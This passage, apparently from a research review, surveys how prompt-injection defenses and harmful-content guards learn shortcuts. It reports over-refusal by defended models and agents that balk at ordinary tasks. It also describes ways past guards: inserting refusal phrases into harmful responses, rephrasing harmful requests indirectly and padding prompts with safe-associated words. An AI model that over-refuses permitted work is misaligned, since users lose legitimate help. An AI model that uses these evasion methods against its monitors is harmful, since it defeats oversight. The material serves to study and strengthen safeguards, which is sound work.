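| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
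| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of first questions and 90% of second ones, but its prompt template put the second question in a separate field marked as input. StruQ trains a model to give less weight to instructions in that field, so leaving the second question unanswered may be close to what the training intended, even though the system instructions asked for both answers. Mistral is better evidence for position bias because its template put both questions in the same user message. Its refusal rate still rose from 2.4% for first questions to 62.2% for second ones with StruQ, and from 1.1% to 89.6% with SecAlign.

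Li and colleagues counted a reply as "refused" whenever they could not extract an answer in the expected format, so the figure includes reasoning that broke off early. They found that Llama-3 with StruQ wrote much shorter replies than the undefended model. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the undefended models in the table saw the questions singly or in pairs. A further test with five questions per prompt helps to resolve this for Mistral, because the undefended model kept answering throughout, while the response rate of the StruQ version dropped sharply from the second question on.

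For trigger words, the paper's control is a neutral technical word. With x for the original prompt, x+t for the prompt with a trigger word and x+r for the prompt with a neutral one, a detector that reacts to the trigger word itself should show the pattern

P(reject | x+t) ≫ P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x+r)

The paper reports that neutral words did not increase rejections, but it gives no rejection rates for them. Its main results compare about 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words, and the two sets differ in more than those words. A more informative test removed the trigger words from the same 113 sentences. The table shows the share of prompts that each detector wrongly rejected.

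| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts | Three trigger words | Same sentences without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Removing the words more than halved the rejections by ProtectAIv2 and eliminated most of those by PromptGuard 2, but made little difference to Deepset. LakeraGuard still rejected 47.7% of the sentences, far more than its 9.1% on ordinary prompts, so it must have been reacting to something else about them, perhaps their subject or the gaps left by the missing words. The LakeraGuard figures are also hard to reconcile with Li and Liu's finding that it rejected only about 20% of the same three-word sentences. The commercial product may have changed between the tests.

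According to the abstract, a single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%. That matches the 49.4-percentage-point gap between LakeraGuard's first two figures, but the sentences behind that gap contain three trigger words each. The trigger words affected the fine-tuned models much less. When Li and colleagues used these models to classify whether a text was an injection, the largest increase was for Llama-3 with SecAlign, from 0% on ordinary prompts to 15.9% on NotInject. Mistral with SecAlign rejected none of the NotInject sentences.

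The evidence for topic bias is the weakest. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over three benchmarks (MMLU, a set of difficult science questions, and a mathematics competition). Mistral's average fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the defense training not covering the tested subjects. They did not measure accuracy on subjects it did cover, so general damage from fine-tuning would produce the same result.

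The topic test may not be independent of the position test either. According to the paper, it used single questions, yet five of its six averages match those from the position test, in which the defended models answered questions in pairs. Much of the apparent topic effect may therefore be the position effect counted again. Accuracy on the first question in each pair is a fairer measure of the loss. On MMLU, it was 8 to 16 points lower with a defense than without one.

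### Agents that fail before they read anything suspicious

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as a file search or a bank transfer and reading the result of each step before taking the next. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested the same defenses on 97 agent tasks involving office files, banking, travel and workplace messages. Each agent had up to ten steps.

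| Model | Valid action at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

At the first step an agent has seen only its instructions and a harmless task, so outside text cannot have caused the failures. The SecAlign models mostly refused. One of them, asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, replied that it could not access files, although its instructions listed the tools for doing so. The StruQ models mostly produced commands that the software could not read. Li and Zhao removed StruQ's special formatting tags and inspected the failed outputs to check that the formatting had not caused these failures.

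Li and Zhao argue that early failures become permanent because the agent keeps repeating them until it runs out of steps. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, but not Llama-3 with StruQ, which failed at the first step in 77% of tasks and still completed 80%. A later version, Meta SecAlign, avoided most of the damage. On Llama-3.1, it took a valid first action in 94.8% of tasks and completed 85.6%. The harm therefore depends on the model and the training, and fine-tuning does not have to cause it.

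The study also includes 61 harmless technical texts with words such as "override" and "bypass", 30 of them general and 31 about security. Llama-3 with StruQ refused 21 of the general texts and 22 of the security texts. Llama-3 with SecAlign refused only 1 general text but 14 security texts, which suggests that it reacted to trigger words mainly when they appeared with security vocabulary. For example, it accepted instructions to override a timeout setting but refused guidance on bypassing certificate checks during software development.

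These counts cannot be used to estimate how often the models refuse harmless text. Li and Zhao selected the 61 items from a larger test because an undefended model had handled them and a defended one had refused, so the undefended models' score of zero refusals follows from the selection. Li and Zhao say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur.

### Wrongful rejections and missed attacks

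A detector that rejects a harmless sentence because it contains "ignore" may still catch an attack without the word if it also responds to other signs.

In Li and Liu's tests, how often a detector rejected harmless text was only loosely connected to how many attacks it missed. PromptGuard rejected almost every NotInject sentence and caught 97% of attacks, while LlamaGuard3 accepted most NotInject sentences but missed most attacks. ProtectAIv2 did poorly on both. Its missed attacks were mostly in a collection of indirect injections, where it caught only 9%, compared with 89% in another collection. Shire and Kim tested a simple list of keywords and patterns as a baseline. It caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their ordinary test data but rejected 23% of the harmless security prompts.

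Li and Zhao go further and say that defense training makes models worse at stopping attacks. Undefended Llama-3 refused 82.7% of their 289 attacks, while the StruQ version refused 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. But they had picked 160 of these attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied, so the selection produced much of the difference.

A more informative comparison used 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts. Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of the attacks, while the undefended model refused 79.6%, and it wrongly rejected only 0.2% of the harmless prompts. The attacks were in the user's message, which this defense trains the model to trust. When Li and Zhao moved them to the field for untrusted data, the model refused 79.6% of them, and wrongful rejections rose to 3.6%.

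Making a detector rely less on trigger words can cause it to miss attacks, because real attacks often contain those words. When Li and Liu applied an existing shortcut-suppression method to their unrepaired detector, the share of NotInject sentences it let through rose from 64.3% to 86.7%, almost as much as with their own repair, but the share of attacks it caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

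## Harmful-request classifiers that learn vocabulary and phrasing

Besides detecting injected instructions, classifiers check whether a user is asking a chatbot for harmful help. Some are guard models, which read the prompt as text. Others are probes, small classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a prompt.

### How the question mark became a sign of safety

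Tasawong and colleagues concentrated on WildGuard, an open guard model with 7 billion parameters, because its training data are public. To find words that could serve as shortcuts, they calculated the local mutual information (LMI) between each word w and each label y, which is either "safe" or "harmful":

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here p(w, y) is how often the word and the label occur together, p(y | w) is how often the label applies when the word is present, and p(y) is how often the label applies overall. The logarithm is zero when the word's presence doesn't change how likely the label is.

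The first factor favours common words. Suppose half the words in a training set come from safe prompts. A word that makes up 2% of the data, with nine in ten of its occurrences in safe prompts, has an LMI with "safe" of 0.018 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.011. A word that makes up 0.01% of the data and occurs only in safe prompts has an LMI of about 0.00007, although it predicts the label perfectly. This ranking suits a search for shortcuts, because a classifier gains most during training from features that occur often.

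In WildGuard's training data, the five strongest signs of a safe prompt were "?", "I", "What", "How" and "can". Much of the data consists of synthetic prompts that follow regular patterns. Safe ones are typically questions, such as how to "crush the competition", while harmful ones are typically commands, such as an order to write a blog post shaming a teenager. The words associated with harm therefore include "Write", "Create" and "Generate", and even "the" and "to". The safe example presumably contains a violent verb to teach the guard that such verbs can be harmless, but because examples like this were questions, they could also teach it that questions are harmless.

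### Adding words to see whether the verdict moves

Tasawong and colleagues tested the guard models WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard, each with word lists from its own training data. They built prompts that were bags of 1 to 100 words, drawn from the 100 words most associated with harm. These prompts contained no request, so the researchers counted every rejection as a mistake. Rejections generally rose with the number of harm-associated words, but not with the number of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The test shows that harm-associated words make rejection more likely, but because people don't send chatbots such prompts, it doesn't show how often those words decide the verdict in practice.

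In the second test, the researchers appended up to 100 words associated with safety to 683 real harmful prompts from OR-Bench, a public test collection. As they added words, the number of prompts wrongly accepted rose gradually, to 20 for WildGuard and 135 for NemoGuard. The guards' error rates on unaltered OR-Bench prompts correspond to about 5 and 40 misses among 683, so misses roughly tripled or quadrupled. WildGuard still stopped 97% of the prompts. The paper plots a curve for random added words but gives no figures for it, so it is unclear how much of the increase any added text would have caused.

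Results on other test collections also suggest that vocabulary influences WildGuard's verdicts but does not fully determine them. The harmful prompts in XSTest contain almost three times as many safe-associated words as harm-associated ones, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of these prompts. Tasawong and colleagues point out that its precision was highest on XSTest (98.4%), where the wording of safe prompts most resembles the training data, and much lower on OR-Bench (39.9%). But precision also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in a collection, so wording may explain only part of that gap.

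### Subtracting the verdict on shuffled text

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to remove the influence of vocabulary without retraining. Their correction runs the guard twice, once on the prompt X and once on the same words in random order. Shuffling is meant to destroy the meaning and keep the keywords, so the second score estimates how much the keywords contribute on their own. The correction subtracts part of it:

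corrected score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

The function f gives the guard's raw scores, λ is a weight based on the proportion of words in the prompt associated with one of the labels, and α sets the strength of the correction. The researchers corrected for harm-associated and safe-associated words separately. These are WildGuard's averages over six test collections:

| Strength α | Recall, harm words corrected | Precision, harm words corrected | Recall, safe words corrected | Precision, safe words corrected |
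|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.4 | 92.2% | 71.5% | 94.3% | 67.8% |
| 0.8 | 89.1% | 73.9% | 94.8% | 66.1% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |

At full strength, correcting for harm-associated words raised precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%, so the guard missed more than twice as many harmful prompts. Correcting for safe-associated words had the opposite effect. F1 never exceeded 80.8, compared with 79.6 without correction.

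The trade-off arises partly because shuffling does not remove all the meaning. If the words of a request for bomb-making instructions were shuffled, a person could probably still guess the subject. The correction therefore subtracts some legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the correction does not teach the guard about intent, and that the problem has to be fixed during training.

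### Probes that failed on new collections

A language model represents each token of a prompt, at each layer, as a long list of numbers. The model computes these numbers before it replies, so a probe that reads them needs very little extra compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned probes from a diagnostic tool into safety monitors that are often faster than text classifiers and use less compute. Probes also seemed likely to rely less on surface features, since a capable model might represent the harmfulness of a request separately from its wording.

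In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines as probes on the activations of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, mainly using the last token at the last layer. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless prompts, with the harmless prompts taken from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two collections. The researchers then tested the probes on three collections not used in training.

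| Malicious training collection | Accuracy on familiar collections | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 79.2–87.6% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 89.0–95.2% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes let through most of the prompts in all three new collections, harmful or not. One possible explanation is that they learned the opposite shortcut from WildGuard's. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that had learned to classify questions as malicious and instructions as harmless would do well on the familiar data and miss nearly every prompt in AdvBench.

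Next, Wang and colleagues gave the original task to a naive Bayes classifier, one of the simplest programs for sorting text. It counts words and short sequences of words, and adds up how typical each is of the two classes:

score = log( p(harmful) / p(harmless) ) + Σ n(w) × log( p(w | harmful) / p(w | harmless) )

The sum runs over all words or sequences w, and n(w) is how often w occurs in the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% across the combinations of collections and was above 95% for most.

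For the third step, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o rephrase these harmless prompts to change the sentence patterns too. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless collection.

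| Model and malicious collection | Accuracy on original data | Swapped prompts correctly passed | Swapped and rephrased prompts correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b, AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b, HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
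| Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

Across all the collections in this experiment, the probes wrongly rejected between 63% and 92% of the swapped prompts.

### What the word counter and the swap establish

The word counter's high accuracy shows that word counts alone can separate these collections. As with the two invented guards that both scored 96%, similar scores do not show that the probes worked the same way.

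The task evidently required little understanding, because even probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words, reached 94% to 98% on familiar data.

The swapped prompts provide evidence that the word counter could not, because they keep the sentence frame of a harmful request but are harmless. A probe that responded only to harm would have accepted them. These probes rejected most of them, so the frame and the remaining words were often enough to trigger a rejection. Alarming words were not necessary, since GPT-4o had replaced them. They still had an effect of their own, as the probes wrongly rejected 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained them. Wang and colleagues did not report how the word counter handled the swapped prompts, so it is unclear whether the probes relied on word counts or on grammar.

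The recovery after rephrasing is limited evidence that the probes can recognise harmless content, because they had passed most prompts from unfamiliar collections and might pass almost anything phrased in an unfamiliar way. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts as well would have been a useful control. If the probes had passed the rephrased versions too, the recovery would reflect a tendency to pass unfamiliar text.

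Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of them correctly, including prompts from collections on which the probes had failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes do not use this understanding. That is plausible, but the reported results do not include the swapped prompts, so they do not show that the models would have passed the test the probes failed.

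### Later work on probes

Research from 2026 suggests that a failure this severe depends on how developers train and test a probe. Fomin trained probes on many collections instead of two. They caught 90.8% of AdvBench when it was held out of training, compared with at most 43.4% in the earlier study, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Fomin also identified 14 features whose usefulness depended on particular collections. Removing them lowered the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

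In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) trained probes on just 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. The probes separated HarmBench and another unseen collection of harmful prompts from harmless ones with an average AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 across 12 small models. Before training, Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so its presence alone separated the two collections with an AUC above 0.99.

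These results don't contradict the earlier collapse, because AUC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts. A probe can rank prompts well and still misclassify most of them if all the scores in a new collection shift to one side of the threshold. At a threshold that wrongly rejected 1% of harmless prompts, Llorente-Saguer's probes caught 80% of the harmful ones on average. The training and test prompts were also more alike than in the earlier case, since AdvBench contains direct instructions.

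Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, used the same two training collections but a harder test, made up of 70 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair share a topic and have a similar form, but one asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work. For example, one might ask how to spread a malicious program and the other how to analyse it after an attack. Schwarz compared probes on five models with two word counters, one based on short sequences of letters.

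| Classifier | AUC, ordinary test data | AUC, matched pairs | AUC, matched pairs, after training on such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 | 0.980–0.995 (three models) |
| Word counters | 0.976–0.987 | 0.535–0.567 | 0.954–0.955 |

On ordinary data, the word counters and the probes performed almost equally well, as Wang and colleagues also found. On the 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the word counters fell nearly to chance, but the probes scored the harmful request higher in 58 to 65 pairs, so they were using something beyond vocabulary. They were still unusable as a guardrail because they mostly detected sensitive subjects. At the threshold chosen on the training collections, they caught 66 to 70 of the harmful requests but wrongly rejected 48 to 69 of the harmless ones.

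The last column shows that the activations contain the missing distinction and that a probe can learn it from suitable examples. It also shows a weakness in the pairs, which language models wrote. A word counter trained on some of the pairs separated the harmful and harmless halves of the others with an AUC of about 0.95, so the halves must differ systematically in vocabulary. The probe's high score after training may partly reflect a new shortcut.

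Another approach changes what the probe reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the user's message, then read the activations at the end of that instruction. On collections held out of training, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, with little change for a Qwen model that already scored highly. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped almost as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign". On Llama, an irrelevant sentence about the ocean did not help, so there the gain came from the request to classify, not the extra text. David and Fomin say they do not claim that their probe reads actual harmfulness.

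### The same request in milder words

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested guard models and probes together. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Two other models checked that the aim had not changed, and two people confirmed this on a sample. Karne set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts.

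The guards all flagged far fewer of the indirect requests than the blunt ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, WildGuard flagged 99% and 54%, and a simple probe flagged 94% and 43%. Gemma 4, the chatbot model they were protecting, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones at least once in eight attempts. The guards were therefore weakest on the same kind of request that the model was least likely to refuse.

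Karne checked whether indirect requests were just milder ones that deserved an answer by having two models grade each answer against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were phrased more mildly. Both graders found a harmful answer to 297 of them.

Karne also subtracted the average activations of one guard, Qwen3Guard, for indirect requests from its average activations for blunt ones, which gives a direction that represents bluntness. Adding this direction to the guard's activations for indirect requests that Gemma had answered, without changing the text, raised the share flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. A direction calculated only from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which is good evidence that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of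 harm.

### Training data in which wording does not predict the label

If a guard learns a shortcut because some feature of the wording predicts the label, the remedy is training data in which that feature doesn't predict the label. Astroware AI, the company behind *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), says it generated a harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory in its training data, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. The smaller version of its guard averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven test collections, higher than any other open guard in the comparison, but an overall score doesn't show how much the harmless counterparts contributed. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) isolated the effect for injection detectors by changing only the training data, which cut the false-alarm rate on harmless look-alikes from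 92–98% to 3–16%.

Karne compared several kinds of training data for Qwen3Guard, again with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The first column of results covers indirect harmful requests that Gemma answered, none of which were in any version's training data.

| Additional training data | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests wrongly rejected | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
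|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8% | 0.6% | 44.2% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42.2% | 0.2% | 46.1% |
| The same, plus harmless look-alikes from OR-Bench | 3.5% | 0.0% | 33.4% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions, ordinary harmless prompts | 97.8% | 16.1% | 64.0% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 88.9% | 1.1% | 55.3% |

Training on all three versions of only the harmful requests taught the guard to treat indirect phrasing as suspicious, and it began to reject harmless requests phrased that way. Adding all three versions of harmless requests largely removed this error. Training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a common remedy for guards that reject too much, made the guard much worse. According to Karne, these look-alikes, which came from OR-Bench, are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, all labelled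 safe, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe whatever the request was for.

Even with the best of these mixtures, the guard wrongly rejected 9.4% of harmless requests containing a word associated with harm, compared with 0.4% before the extra training. Karne reduced this rate from 9.4% to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with such words in all three versions and penalising changes to the guard's original scores on harmless text. These changes also reduced recall on harmful requests that used persuasion from 36% to 23%.

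A guard can still react to wording when it has to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that guards trained to do this by imitating examples often described a harmless prompt correctly and then labelled it harmful, apparently because of words in their own description. One such guard summarised a prompt as a question about instructions "for" illegal activities and labelled it harmful. Another guard, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote "on" instead of "for" in an otherwise identical summary and labelled the prompt safe.

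## Response filters that read an apology as a sign of safety

Some guard models check the chatbot's response as well as the user's request, reading the two together to decide whether the response is harmful. For each exchange, WildGuard judges whether the request is harmful, whether the response refuses it, and whether the response is harmful. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats refusal and harm as separate questions because a response can be harmless whether or not it refuses. For example, a chatbot asked how to kill a Python process may explain how or may wrongly refuse, and both responses are harmless.

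A reply can open with an apology and a refusal, then give the harmful instructions anyway. The refusal phrase is evidence about the speaker's stance, but it does not show that the rest of the text is safe. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that several guards treat the phrase as if it showed this.

### An empty cell in the training data

Feng and colleagues first examined two data sets used to train guards, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. They counted how the responses to harmful prompts were labelled:

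| Label of the response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Total | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "harmless". A classifier that called every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89% of the harm labels in WildGuardMix and 93% in GR-Train.

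The zero partly results from how Rao and colleagues built the data. They had language models write both a refusal and a compliance for each synthetic prompt, then had GPT-4 label the results. Their instructions told GPT-4 to judge whether a response was harmful only when the response did not refuse. They also define a reply that refuses and then complies as a compliance, so any such replies would appear in the table's third row. The audit counts these labels, not the phrases themselves, so it doesn't show how many harmful responses in the training data already contain an apology.

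### Adding one sentence to a harmful response

To find out whether guards had learned the association, Feng and colleagues tested nine guards from six families on responses that people or other models had labelled harmful. They used 282 responses from WildGuardTest, the test portion of WildGuardMix, and 394 from the test portion of Aegis2. They inserted one short sentence into each response and left the prompt and the original words unchanged.

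Three of the sentences were refusals, modelled on the most frequent ones in WildGuardMix. The other three were control insertions: one announcing the requested information, one saying that the topic involves safety considerations, and one saying that Paris is the capital of France. Each refusal went at the start, middle or end of the response, without splitting a sentence.

For a harmful response x, a refusal phrase p and a position s, let I(x, p, s) be 1 if the guard called x harmful before the insertion and harmless afterwards, and 0 otherwise. The detection failure rate for the three phrases is

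DFR@3(s) = (1/N) × Σ max I(x, p, s)

where the maximum is over the three phrases, the sum is over all harmful responses, and N is their number. In words, it is the share of harmful responses that the guard caught at first but passed after at least one of the three phrases. Responses that the guard missed from the start count towards N but cannot count as failures. The rate therefore cannot exceed the guard's recall, and a guard that catches very little will look robust.

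The table gives the results on WildGuardTest with the sentence at the start. The last column shows the same calculation for the three control sentences.

| Guard | Training data | Caught when unaltered | Lost after a refusal phrase | Lost after a control sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
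| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's figures are 37.72% for refusals and 0.71% for controls. It had originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so the refusals made it miss more than half of those. The control sentences had almost no effect, so the refusals must have changed the verdicts. For the two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, the rate after a refusal was about 5%, close to their rates for the controls.

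The 8B versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard were also only about two percentage points above their controls. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the plainest refusal reversed 0.35% of verdicts, compared with 3.90% for the control sentence about safety considerations. These figures give little sign that this guard reacts to refusals in particular.

The position of the phrase made little difference to WildGuard, which lost 55% on the Aegis2 test responses with the phrase at the start, 56% with it in the middle and 59% with it at the end. Llama Guard 3 lost the most when the phrase came last, with losses of 39% for the 1B version and 24% for the 8B version. The published controls test a neutral sentence only at the start of WildGuardTest responses, so its effect in other positions or on other datasets is unclear.

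In the three families with two sizes, the smaller guard usually did worse. Averaged over both test sets and all three positions, the gap was 6.3 percentage points for GuardReasoner, 7.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 7.0 for Qwen3Guard. But size cannot be the main factor across families, because WildGuard, one of the larger guards, was the most easily misled.

### Complete refusals and familiar refusals

Feng and colleagues also cut two of the refusals into pieces and tested each piece on WildGuard. The words "I cannot" at the start reversed the verdict on 4.6% of the harmful responses. Adding a verb raised this to 10.0%, and the complete sentence raised it to 21.4%. An apology alone reversed 7.1%, an apology with an unfinished refusal 16.0%, and one with a complete refusal 37.7%. The end of the sentence alone, "fulfill your request", reversed none.

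They conclude that the effect grows as the phrase expresses a more complete refusal, and that the growing number of keywords cannot explain this. However, the complete sentences also most closely matched common phrases in WildGuard's training data. Another of their tests suggests that this familiarity matters. A differently worded refusal, which declined to give information or guidance on the topic, was just as complete but reversed only 7.1% of WildGuard's verdicts, no more than the apology alone. Against GuardReasoner 1B, the same sentence was the most effective of six refusals, reversing 18.9% of verdicts.

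Trying more phrases also finds more failures in some guards. With six refusals instead of three, GuardReasoner 1B's failure rate rose from 21.7% to 28.1%, while WildGuard's barely changed. The three-phrase rates are therefore useful for comparing guards at a fixed number of attempts, but they are not upper limits.

One possible explanation is that the added phrase makes the guard misclassify the whole response as a refusal. This can be tested because five of the guards output a separate refusal label. When a phrase changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless, it also changed the refusal label from "compliance" to "refusal" 62% of the time, compared with 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. This misclassification may account for many of WildGuard's errors, but a guard can also pass a harmful response without changing its refusal label.

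### Whether the training data are to blame

The insertion experiment shows that refusal phrases change verdicts, because nothing else in the exchange changed. The claim that imbalanced training data caused this sensitivity is based on a comparison between guards. As a group, the three guards trained on the audited data were the most affected, and the two trained on Aegis2 or its derivative were the least affected. But these guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods, and nobody outside the companies that built Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard knows whether their training data have the same imbalance.

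*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible remedy by adding 5,200 synthetic safe responses to harmful prompts. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the possible consequences or change to a safer subject. Because many of these responses are harmless but contain no standard refusal, a guard trained on them should be more likely to learn other signs of harmlessness. The dataset still lacks harmful responses worded as refusals, however, because its labelling rules mark refusals as safe.

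A direct test would be to train the same guard with and without the additional responses, then evaluate both versions on responses with refusal phrases inserted. Ghosh and colleagues trained both versions but compared them only on ordinary test data. The additional data lowered the F1 score on Aegis2's own test responses from 0.876 to 0.866 but raised it on responses to XSTest prompts from 0.847 to 0.883. Neither result shows whether the additional data protect against the shortcut. Feng and colleagues did not report refusal-phrase results for the version trained without the additional data.

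Guards' training data are probably not the only source of the association between apologies and safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general-purpose language models as judges of safety. Each model compared a response with the same response plus an opening apology, and judged which was safer or whether they tied. The correct answer was a tie, but nine judges favoured the apologetic version by 39 to 97 percentage points (the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost). Command R Plus showed almost no preference, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

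A closing offer of further help never produced a margin above 17 points in either direction, so the judges weren't reacting to just any added sentence. The judges were general models following instructions, not specialised guards. Since chatbots often apologise when they refuse, a model could learn to associate apologies with safety from ordinary training.

Comparing near-identical texts probably exaggerates the effect, because even a slight preference can decide every comparison. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare responses from two different models, adding apologies to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 points, which could still change which model looks safer. They also found that judges that agreed more with human raters were not necessarily less sensitive to such additions. If most safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can agree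 with people by detecting the apology.

### Switching off parts of the guard

Feng and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. A language model's layers contain attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text, and neurons, which process it at each position. The researchers froze each guard's weights and gave every head and neuron a switch. They then looked for a small set of heads and neurons that caused the mistakes after a refusal phrase but that the guard didn't otherwise need.

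To find this set, they trained two complementary versions of the guard. The first keeps the components whose switches are on, and learns to reproduce correct or ordinary verdicts. The second reverses every switch and learns to reproduce the mistaken verdicts. With M for the switches, the method minimises

loss = 10 × L_correct(M) + L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 × L_size

The first two terms measure how far each version is from its target outputs, and the third penalises assigning too many components to the second version. The usual training set had 300 harmful responses containing a phrase that had reversed the guard's verdict, plus 75 ordinary refusals and 75 ordinary compliances. Afterwards, the researchers permanently switched off the components assigned to the second version, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

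They repaired seven guards, leaving out the two resistant ones. The table shows average detection failure rates before and after.

| Test set | Phrase at start | Phrase in middle | Phrase at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.39% → 3.44% | 7.66% → 2.28% | 12.17% → 2.82% |
| Aegis2 | 20.35% → 4.14% | 19.73% → 5.23% | 25.34% → 6.31% |
| BeaverTails | 17.00% → 4.00% | 16.76% → 4.20% | 18.30% → 4.33% |

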